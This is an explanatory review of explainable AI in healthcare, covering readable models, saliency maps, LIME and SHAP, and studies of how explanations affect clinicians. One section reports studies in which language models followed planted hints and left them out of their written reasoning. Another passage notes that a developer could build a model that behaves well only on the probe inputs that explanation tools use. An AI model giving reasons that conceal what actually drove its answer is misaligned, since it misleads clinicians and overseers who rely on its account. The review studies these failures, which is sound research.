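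Ghassemi and co-authors make a similar distinction. They think explanations can be useful for studying a model in general but not for judging a single output. Cinà and colleagues reply that this depends on the data. A single pixel has no meaning, so when an explanation highlights a nodule, a radiologist can't tell whether the nodule is what the network recognised. But body mass index and blood glucose mean the same thing to a doctor in every case. If she sees that a model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless, she can reject the prediction and report the problem to whoever maintains the model.

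Grote describes how Nenad Tomašev and colleagues examined a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They set individual inputs to zero to see how the prediction changed, and checked whether the network could also predict known signs of kidney damage. Grote calls this a useful sanity check but points out that, with so many inputs, it can't guarantee stable performance. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, so an auditor who finds an unfamiliar pattern may not know whether it is a shortcut or a real medical discovery.

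### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin would avoid much of this work by using a model that people can read. She thinks developers too readily assume that such a model must be less accurate, and she has two main arguments against that assumption.

Developers usually train a model more than once, correcting the data and choosing better features after they look at the results. A readable model makes this easier because it exposes mistakes in the data, as GA2M did with the heart rates that staff had recorded as zero. A slightly less accurate method could therefore produce a more accurate model in the end.

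Her other argument is that a data set often allows many different models to predict about equally well. Suppose *F* is a family of possible models, *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f*, and *f*\* is the best model in the family. The good models are those that satisfy

*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *ε*

where *ε* is a small loss of accuracy that nobody would mind. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. If the set is large, Rudin argues, it probably contains a model that people can read.

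This is a reason to search for a readable model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. The readable model has to belong to the family *F*, and there may be millions of equally good networks for reading mammograms, none of which a person could follow. Even when a readable model exists, finding it can be a hard mathematical problem.

### Three models that show their working

Readable models differ in how much they reveal. The simplest is a points score, such as CURB-65, which doctors use to judge how severe pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, a breathing rate of at least 30 a minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. A confused 70-year-old whose other results are normal scores 2, and a doctor would usually consider admitting her.

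Points are easy to add up but crude. On her 65th birthday, a patient's score rises by a whole point, although her risk has hardly changed since the day before. When Caruana and colleagues made a similar simplification to GA2M, replacing its continuous measurements with ranges that medical experts had chosen, the AUC fell by about 0.01.

The curves in an additive model like GA2M can rise gradually, so the model avoids these jumps where the data don't show them. But a doctor needs a computer to do the sum, and has to inspect dozens of curves instead of five criteria.

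Neither method works directly on an image, because a pixel has no fixed meaning that a curve could represent. One solution is to build a network that expresses its result through concepts radiologists already use. Grote's main example is a mammography model that Alina Barnett, Rudin and others published in 2021. Radiologists marked the edges of breast lesions in some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples of different kinds of edge from these. Given a new mammogram, the network finds the relevant regions, compares them with the stored examples, and uses the similarities to estimate the chance of cancer.

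A model like this would let the radiologist dispute its comparisons. It might match the edge of the nodule to the ragged edge of an earlier cancer, and she could look at both images and decide that they aren't alike. She still couldn't follow how the network measured the resemblance, because its earlier layers are as hard to interpret as any other network's.

### Grote's doubts

Grote broadly supports readable models, but he thinks their advocates claim more than they have shown. He calls points-based scores, regressions and small decision trees strongly interpretable, and networks with some readable parts moderately interpretable. He doubts that strongly interpretable models can replace the best networks for reading images, so only moderately interpretable models remain as candidates for that task.

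It is then hard to say what makes a model inherently interpretable. Grote asks whether it matters if a map of important regions is part of the network's last layers or comes from a separate method afterwards. The mammography example gives a partial answer. Its comparison with stored images contributes to the prediction, whereas a saliency map made for a finished network contributes nothing to the output and could be wrong. But even a comparison that the model uses can mislead a radiologist if the images the network treats as similar don't look similar to her.

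Grote also questions the practical benefits. He cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in fairly simple models, because they had too much information to process. The mammography model depends on known diagnostic criteria, since radiologists had to know which edges to mark. The method may not work for diseases where doctors don't yet know what to look for.

He still has doubts about Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate. He points out that the claim is about the models people have built so far, so a better black box could refute it for any given task. Even then, he would lean towards a model whose behaviour people understand and that performs consistently across hospitals, over one that does brilliantly under some conditions and fails badly under others. London could share the preference for stability, but he would want tests to show that a model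 is stable.

### Where accuracy suffers

Rudin's claim is well supported for patient records made up of named measurements. GA2M matched or beat the less readable methods on both of Caruana's tasks. Cinà and colleagues mention a stroke prediction model by Letham and co-authors that was as accurate as the best machine learning methods and as easy to interpret as a conventional medical score. Cinà and colleagues also accept that some readable models lose accuracy.

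Epic's two sepsis models differed in more than readability, so comparing them can't show how large that loss is. To measure it, someone would have to train an additive model on the newer version's labels, with the same tuning, and test both on the same patients.

The evidence for images is weaker. The mammography model's AUC was about 0.84, while the radiologists it was compared with reached 0.91. Grote notes that the study leaves unclear how an unrestricted network would have done, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from making the model readable. Another design, BagNet, classifies small patches of an image and adds up the results, so people can see how much each patch contributed. It came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday photographs. That is encouraging, but a tumour's significance may depend on how it relates to the rest of the organ, which a model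 that classifies patches separately could miss.

Test scores may also exaggerate the advantage of an unrestricted network. Grote cites a review of medical imaging by Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina, who warn that developers can tune models so closely to one benchmark that small gains on it mean little elsewhere. A readable model with a slightly lower score might do as well or better in a new hospital. This is plausible, but advocates of readable models would have to test both models in new hospitals to show it.

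Large language models are harder still, because nobody knows how to write a points score that can summarise a referral letter. Cinà and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as dissecting a model to find which parts produce which behaviours. Researchers can sometimes identify a part and check its role by altering it. This could help an auditor investigate a particular fault, but it doesn't give a doctor a calculation she can follow from the letter to the summary.

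A hospital could split a prediction task into two steps. A language model would first read the notes and list the facts that a readable model uses, such as "confused" and "breathing rate 32", with the sentence that supports each one. CURB-65 or an additive model would then calculate the risk from those facts. A doctor could check the facts against the notes and the risk against the formula, but she would still have to read all the notes to find out whether the language model had left something out.

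## Why are post hoc explanations said to give false assurance?

A hospital that has bought a black box can rarely replace it with a points score, but the supplier can add a post hoc explanation. Suppose the next release of the radiologist's software colours the nodule red. She may then trust the flag more, but critics think this added trust is often unearned because of how such explanations are made.

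### Gradients, neighbours and averages

A gradient saliency map starts with a finished network *f* and one image. For each pixel *x*ᵢ, a program calculates how fast the network's output would change if that pixel alone became slightly brighter:

*s*ᵢ = |∂*f* / ∂*x*ᵢ|

If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 moves the output by 0.002, the pixel scores 0.2. The program finds all the scores in one backward pass through the network, much as in training but without changing the weights. It then colours the pixels with the highest scores.

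These scores measure only how the output responds to tiny changes in the image. When a network gives a probability of cancer near 100%, a small change to any one pixel may hardly affect the output, even if erasing the whole nodule would reverse it.

Many medical studies use a related but coarser method called Grad-CAM. The later layers of an image network contain small grids, each showing where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average of its gradients, then adds the weighted grids into one map.

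LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) doesn't need the network's weights. Suppose a black box gives a patient a 40% risk of sepsis. LIME explains the figure in four steps:

1. It invents many similar patients by altering the real patient's inputs. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) used 5,000 for each explanation.
2. It runs the black box on every invented patient.
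3. It gives more weight to the ones who most resemble the real patient.
4. It fits a short formula, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the black box's outputs.

If *g* is the formula and *π*(*z*) is the weight given to an invented patient *z*, LIME looks for a simple *g* that keeps this total small:

Σ *π*(*z*) [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]²

The coefficients in *g* are the explanation, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses. Suppose the predicted risk stays flat until lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, reaches 4, and then jumps. For a patient at 3, lactate would look irrelevant in a narrow neighbourhood and decisive in a wide one.

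SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the payoff is the difference between a patient's prediction and the average prediction. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the prediction. For inputs not yet added, the program usually substitutes other patients' values and averages the resulting predictions.

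Suppose the black box predicts a 10% risk with neither lactate nor age known, 20% with lactate alone, 15% with age alone, and 40% with both. Lactate adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. Age adds 5 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 12.5. The two scores sum to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%.

Caruana's pneumonia data has 46 inputs, and treating each one as either known or unknown gives about 70 trillion combinations. For most black boxes, SHAP programs therefore estimate the scores from a sample of these combinations.

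### Two models with the same explanation

A second model could produce the same scores by simply adding the two effects.

| Inputs known | First model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Lactate alone | 20% | 27.5% |
| Age alone | 15% | 22.5% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| **SHAP score for lactate** | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| **SHAP score for age** | 12.5 points | 12.5 points |

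In the first model, high lactate raises the predicted risk much more in an old patient than in a young one. The separate effects of old age and high lactate total 15 points, but together the two add 30, and SHAP splits the extra 15 equally between them. The additive model has no such interaction, but a doctor who saw only the SHAP scores could not tell which model she was using.

Suppose the laboratory rings to say that the patient's lactate result came from someone else's blood. The doctor subtracts 17.5 points from 40% and gets 22.5%. That is correct for the additive model, but the first model would return 15%. If the hospital treats patients above 20%, she would treat this patient even though the software would no longer flag them.

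SHAP's scores here are correct averages, and the doctor misread an average as the effect of removing one input. An extended version of SHAP reports interactions separately and would distinguish the two models, but with 46 inputs there are too many pairs for anyone to read at a bedside.

### Where a model looked and what it saw there

The red patch on the radiologist's scan contains the nodule's edge, its density, a nearby blood vessel, and perhaps some texture produced by the scanner. The heat map doesn't show which of these raised the network's output. A network that classified the nodule as harmless might have produced a red patch in the same place.

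Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that viewers interpret the map in the model's favour. The map shows which area of the image influenced the model, and viewers assume that the model relied on the same feature there that they would have. A radiologist who thinks ragged edges are suspicious will probably conclude that the software detected the ragged edge.

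A map can therefore cast doubt on a model more easily than it can support it. If the red patch covers a text marker in the corner, she has good reason to be suspicious. If it covers the nodule, she has learned only that the nodule affected the software's output, and the reason for the flag may still be bad.

Feature attribution is less vulnerable because lactate, unlike a pixel, means something by itself. But a score of 17.5 points doesn't show why lactate raised the predicted risk. Doctors tend to order the test for patients who already look ill, so the model may be responding partly to the order itself. A doctor who reads the score as a sign of failing circulation would be making the same kind of favourable guess.

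Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explainability methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection against bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough internal and external validation instead, and caution against making explainability a requirement.

### Ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to using one model to make predictions and another to explain them. The second model is trained to match the first one's outputs, so its explanations may not reflect how the first model produced its predictions. They call the result "ersatz understanding" because users think they understand the black box better when they don't.

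Critics also expect practical harm. Changing a few pixels can completely change the explanation, and even an expert could not say why. After a mistake, investigators might study the approximation instead of the function that caused the error. Readers like a good story and may become overconfident when given one. And if regulators approved only models that a simple explanation fits well, developers might have to give up more accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data.

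Babic and colleagues still accept that researchers can use several post hoc approximations to generate hypotheses and then test them. They want an interpretable model from the outset where fairness requires open rules, as in deciding which kidney patients get a scarce dialysis machine, even if that model is somewhat less accurate.

Their description fits LIME better than it fits gradient maps or SHAP. A gradient map is computed from the black box's own weights, and SHAP scores, when computed in full, are exact averages of its outputs. Neither is an invented rationale, so the danger that readers will infer too much from them is greater than the danger that they misrepresent the model.

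Rudin makes a more general argument, which Hatherley and colleagues quote. An explanation completely faithful to the black box would equal it, so nobody would need the original. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere.

This argument is convincing against a formula that is supposed to stand in for the whole model. If the formula agrees with the black box on 95% of patients, a program can check whether today's patient is one of the other 5%. But even when the outputs match, the formula and the model may have reached them in different ways. The argument is weaker against partial descriptions, because the things an explanation has to leave out don't make it false. For example, "This model ignores the patient's postcode" can be entirely true, though it is far simpler than the model.

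### Tests that a map can fail

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and other researchers published a simple check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and regenerated its saliency maps. A map that stays the same cannot be reflecting what the network learned, as Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating Explainability*.

Some methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which worked like an edge detector whatever the network's weights or training data (Elangovan and Ting, 2026, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*). Such a method could trace the ribs and the nodule in sharp detail for a network never trained on a scan. A radiologist would probably find the picture convincing because it resembles the anatomy.

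Passing this check shows only that the weights make some difference to the map. A more demanding test erases the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, erasing the top-ranked input should have the largest effect.

Lago and colleagues at the FDA tried several such tests on 150 synthetic mammograms, half containing a lesion in a known position. They compared two kinds of map for the same lesion detector. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect, matched the lesions better and scored higher for fidelity than Eigen CAM, which summarises the main patterns in the network's internal grids. But the maps changed noticeably when the team simulated a lower X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the detector's accuracy held steady.

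Their fidelity results should be read with some caution. In one example they count as high fidelity, erasing the highlighted area changed the map a great deal but left the prediction unchanged. By the deletion test they describe elsewhere, that would be evidence that the highlighted area didn't matter much.

In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays showing ten kinds of finding, such as lung lesions and an enlarged heart. All seven methods were significantly worse than the radiologists at locating the findings, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*.

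That result may mean that the map wrongly shows what the network used, or that it correctly shows the network used something other than the lesion. Lago and colleagues therefore separate fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network used, from plausibility, which is how well it matches what an expert would highlight. If a network distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones by text in the background, an accurate map will highlight the text and score badly for plausibility. Saporta's result is a good reason not to use the maps to locate disease, but it can't show how faithful they are.

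### When two methods disagree

Arun and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps from different networks trained for the same medical task. Elangovan and Ting report that reproducibility between the networks was consistently low. The maps could still be accurate, since the networks may have relied on different parts of the image. But a hospital that changed supplier could get the same diagnosis with a different explanation.

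Elangovan and Ting's experiment separates the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the network. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19, and made maps at an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both stages. They measured the overlap between two maps by dividing the area both highlight by the area either highlights. If each map highlights 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

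| Overlap between early and late maps | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The model whose explanations look the most stable depends on the explanation method, with InceptionV3 ranking first under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with LayerCAM but 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A supplier could choose the method that made its product look better.

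Elangovan and Ting overstate this when they call it a complete reversal, because ResNet50V2 came last both times. We should also expect some change, because the networks were still learning between the two stages and a faithful map should change when the network does. But both methods examined the same networks, so the differences between the two columns must come from the methods.

Explanations of patient records can be unstable even when the model is fixed. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that LIME can explain the same patient differently from one run to the next, because it generates a new set of synthetic neighbours each time. The risk is greatest for unusual patients and those near a decision boundary, who are often the patients doctors most need help with.

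*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found a similar problem with SHAP. In its leading example, a model confidently classed a loan application as a bad risk. The model and its output stayed the same, but the ranking of the reasons varied substantially between runs. Newer ways of estimating the scores made their sizes vary less, but the rankings were about as unstable as with random sampling. The example comes from lending, so it doesn't show how often the reasons for a sepsis alert would change.

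LIME and SHAP also test models on artificial patients, some of them impossible, such as a pregnant man. According to earlier research cited in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, a dishonest developer can exploit this with a model that discriminates against real patients but behaves well on artificial ones, which makes its explanations look harmless.

### Language models that write out their reasons

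A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. Asked about a patient, it may list the findings and several possible diagnoses before settling on one. Unlike a saliency map, this text can affect the answer, because the model produces each new word partly from the words it has already written. But the written reasons may not be the ones that determined the answer.

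Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that irrelevant features of a question could influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Arcuschin and colleagues extended the finding to ordinary, unbiased questions in 2025, and that rates varied widely between models.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, they added a hint to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned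 it in about half of cases, but followed it about as often as the others.

This is strong evidence that a written explanation can omit the real cause of an answer, because the hint clearly changed the answers. An explicit hint is unusual in a hospital, but a referral letter saying "probably anxiety" might have a similar effect. A doctor who read only the model's account of the symptoms wouldn't know that the letter had influenced its answer.

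The other tests are harder to interpret. Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model to quote the part of the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out those parts one at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026), six models answered 150 exam questions and named the clinical concepts behind each answer. Removing a named concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

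A good doctor might do no better on such a test. A doctor whose patient has crushing chest pain, an abnormal heart tracing and high troponin will diagnose a heart attack. She would probably do the same if any one of those findings were missing, even though all three were among her reasons. Bolla and colleagues found that removing findings changed 39.8% of incorrect answers but only 21.2% of correct ones. They suspect that the models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise afterwards, but correct answers may just have more evidence behind them, like the doctor's diagnosis.

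Some answers may also have changed by chance. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, the models' answers varied, and the least consistent model gave its usual answer in only 73% of runs. A model whose answers vary by chance could look as if it depends on every concept it mentions.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed a clinical detail in the question and checked whether the model's reasoning reflected the change. For example, they changed *acute* to *chronic* in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still reasoned about the acute illness and gave the same answer. Across the models whose reasoning was visible, the reasoning didn't reflect the change and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such edits.

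An unchanged answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. Reasoning can also leave out a detail because it makes no difference. The mountain sickness case is more worrying, because the reasoning describes an illness that the question no longer mentions. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written steps left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the models didn't rely on them much. But the models could still see the question and may have solved it again. Most of the models were also small, and the team couldn't read the reasoning of the commercial ones.

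Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper that argues reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another that argues the measured rate depends on the method. Every experiment described here used multiple-choice questions or something similar, so the percentages may not apply to a model reading a real patient's notes. The hint experiment still shows that a doctor can't assume a fluent rationale is complete.

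### Should users see the reasoning?

Lack and colleagues think suppliers should stop presenting software's written reasoning to users as an explanation. They accept that written reasoning can make answers more accurate and help developers moderate a system. But they object that sentences such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection" sound like someone thinking, which makes it natural for readers to treat the software as a colleague. They think people defer to the software when they both treat it this way and believe it is more expert than they are, a belief its reputation encourages.

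Users may not even see the original reasoning. Some products hide it, or show only a summary written by a smaller model or a label such as "evaluating". A doctor could then learn little about the version on her screen from even an accurate test of the full text.

Lack and colleagues also argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation would not be enough. It could show exactly how a model reached a wrong diagnosis, and a clinician might still accept the diagnosis. Even a clinician who relied on the model to the right degree would still have to weigh its answer against the examination, the other tests and the patient's wishes.

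They concede that evidence of harmful deference outside medicine is largely anecdotal. Their recommendation may also go too far, because a written rationale can contain claims a doctor can check. If the model writes that a patient's potassium is 6.1, the doctor can check the record. The figure may be a good reason for treatment even if something else drove the model's answer. A supplier could keep this benefit by showing the relevant results with links to the record and omitting the first-person story about how the model thought. The doctor would still have to look for evidence the model had left out.

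### In defence of approximations

Hatherley and colleagues deny that post hoc explanations are useless just because they are approximations. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and people rely on human experts who may be rationalising too.

Some defenders of post hoc explanations think a good approximation of a model can give users functional understanding, the ability to predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations improved this ability. A doctor with this ability has some grounds for deciding how much weight to give an output, even without knowing how the model works internally.

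Hatherley and colleagues also think an explanation can help a clinician justify a decision, especially alongside information about how the system was built and tested. To distinguish a justification from the real reason, they describe a manager who refuses to buy new equipment, saying there is no money, when he is really worried about how it would change his job. The lack of money is still a good reason to refuse. But they admit that such reasons are a poor guide to action, because he wouldn't change his mind if the money appeared. Similarly, if a post hoc explanation leads a doctor to think a risk score is high because of lactate, she will expect the score to fall when the lactate is corrected, but it may not.

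Their defence does counter the claim that an explanation must be perfectly faithful to be worth having. They also extend the charge of a double standard to critics who reject software because its explanations can be biased or inspire too much confidence, but accept the same faults in colleagues' explanations.

This defence doesn't answer the technical tests. Physicists can safely ignore friction in a calculation because they know when it matters, but a doctor who reads a LIME explanation usually doesn't know whether it fails for her patient. A method that draws the same map for a trained network and a random one can't help anyone predict what the trained network will do. Researchers can measure functional understanding, so they have to show that each method provides it before the defence applies to that method.

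The comparison with human experts also has limits, because the radiologist can question a colleague but not a red patch.

Some of the remedies Hatherley and colleagues suggest would help. One is to make clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's. Another is to combine several explanations or show more than one. If two maps of the nodule disagreed, the radiologist would know not to trust either very much, though she would not know which was closer to the truth.

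Babic and colleagues suggest letting users change the inputs and see what the model returns, which is sometimes a more direct route to functional understanding. The doctor with the mislabelled blood sample could remove the lactate result and run the model again. If the model was built to accept missing values, she would get 15% from the model itself, not from an approximation of it. This works less well for images, because a scan with the nodule painted out may be unlike anything in the training data. It also shows only how the model responds to a different number, not whether lowering the patient's lactate would make the patient safer.

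## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Critics of post hoc explanations expect the red patch to make the radiologist accept flags she should reject, while defenders expect it to help her tell correct flags from incorrect ones. Researchers can test both predictions by giving clinicians explanations and recording what they decide.

### The same AI with and without an explanation

To learn what the patch adds, researchers have to compare radiologists who see both the flag and the patch with radiologists who see only the flag. If they instead compare them with radiologists who have no software, they may credit the patch with an improvement that came from the flag.

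*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI's prediction, and then with the prediction and a saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both. The prediction alone accounted for 5.2 points of the gain, and the remaining 0.8 could easily be chance. A supplier could still truthfully say that explainable AI raised accuracy by six points.

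Researchers also have to score correct and incorrect outputs separately. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, clinicians are right 80% of the time, and an explanation is so persuasive that clinicians accept every output. Their accuracy rises to 90%, but they no longer catch any of the AI's mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that the clinician could have rejected. A good explanation would reduce over-reliance without leading clinicians to reject more correct outputs.

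### Why asking about trust isn't enough

Many researchers ask clinicians how much they trust the AI, which takes only a questionnaire. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) covers ten studies that had measured this by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on things like how complex and coherent the explanation was. One study had two physicians, and another didn't clearly report how many clinicians took part. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate or worse in all ten.

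Trust and accuracy can change independently, so even better studies of trust would not settle whether explanations improve decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment by Susanne Gaube and others in which 223 physicians read chest X-rays with and without explanatory annotations. Emergency and internal medicine physicians diagnosed more accurately with the annotations but were no more confident in their diagnoses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), by contrast, explanations made dermatologists more confident and more trusting, but the gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

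In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease using explanations in four formats, such as a table or a decision tree. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They were right more than 95% of the time, so a better format could not have raised it much. The experiment can't show whether having an explanation was better than having none, because every format included one.

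Clinicians can also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six types of AI output and often understood less than they thought.

### A deliberately biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice a bad model. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

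Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. One rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps, and some of that model's maps highlighted bone, which can show a patient's age but not pneumonia.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Normal AI, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Normal AI with explanation | +4.4 points |
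| Biased AI, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost because of the biased models. Even that gain may be due to chance, since its 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes heat maps will expose shortcuts. But the clinicians were not radiologists, who might have paid more attention to a highlighted bone.

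Some evidence suggests that specialists don't do much better. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical details, didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so the result doesn't depend on the faults of any particular saliency method. In another study, eye tracking showed that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe.

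### Radiologists and dermatologists who did better

Julian Senoner and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays, and those who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's output. This is the right comparison for judging explanations, and the participants were specialists doing a familiar task. But an average gain can come from catching more of the AI's mistakes or from accepting more of its correct answers, and only the first would show that the maps protect against the AI's errors.

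*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists. They were shown 16 images each, eight of melanomas and eight of harmless moles, along with an AI's diagnoses. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and diagnoses with explanations, which named a feature dermatologists use to recognise melanoma or a mole and outlined where it appeared.

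Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse, and 22 stayed the same. Each image counted for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half an image per dermatologist.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because everyone saw the plain AI first and no group saw it twice. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering particular images. The 25 dermatologists who took the test on site improved by 2.3 points, which was not significant on its own.

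The dermatologists could also have improved by agreeing with the AI more often, because it was more accurate than they were. Its balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the test images from which the team drew the 48 used in the study. However, agreement rose only from 86% to 87% in the cases with eye-tracking data, which suggests that deference doesn't account for the whole gain.

### Lay people and family doctors

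A larger experiment did score correct and incorrect outputs separately. Xuhai Xu and colleagues published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures below are from the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues).

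In one study, 623 people without medical training tried to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images, and the AI was right about 10 of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images.

| Change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
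|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

People who read a written explanation did best overall (last column) because the AI was right five times out of six, but they were also misled most when it was wrong. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, and the effects in the first two columns had stayed the same, people would have done better with the prediction alone.

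The differences in the last column were not statistically significant. When the AI was wrong, the written explanation caused more harm than the plain prediction, and that difference was significant, though not by much (*p* = 0.035).

The written explanations persuaded people partly because they sounded plausible whichever answer they supported. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model supported the diagnosis by writing that one half of the mole didn't match the other.

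The team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing their own diagnoses for a range of skin conditions. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI raised this by 21.5 points overall. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with a written explanation, but in the preprint this difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.268). HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation, which is true of the averages but doesn't account for this uncertainty.

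Wrong AI predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, and Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians got nearly nine in ten cases wrong unaided and so had little accuracy to lose. If bad advice led them to replace one wrong diagnosis with another, their score would not have changed.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives better support. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right. Written explanations had one clear benefit for the physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations than without AI.

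The timing of the AI's output also affected the physicians. Among those who read written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the output before making their own diagnosis. This supports Hatherley and colleagues' proposal that clinicians record their own judgement first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

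### Faulty reasons for an insulin dose

A wrong prediction usually comes with an explanation that supports it, so it is hard to tell whether the prediction or the explanation misled people. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the explanation but kept the AI's recommendation the same.

Eight clinicians in China chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first unaided, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with that dose and a list of the factors behind it. The researchers measured how far each choice was from the dose three specialists recommended.

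| | Average distance from the specialists' dose | Confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

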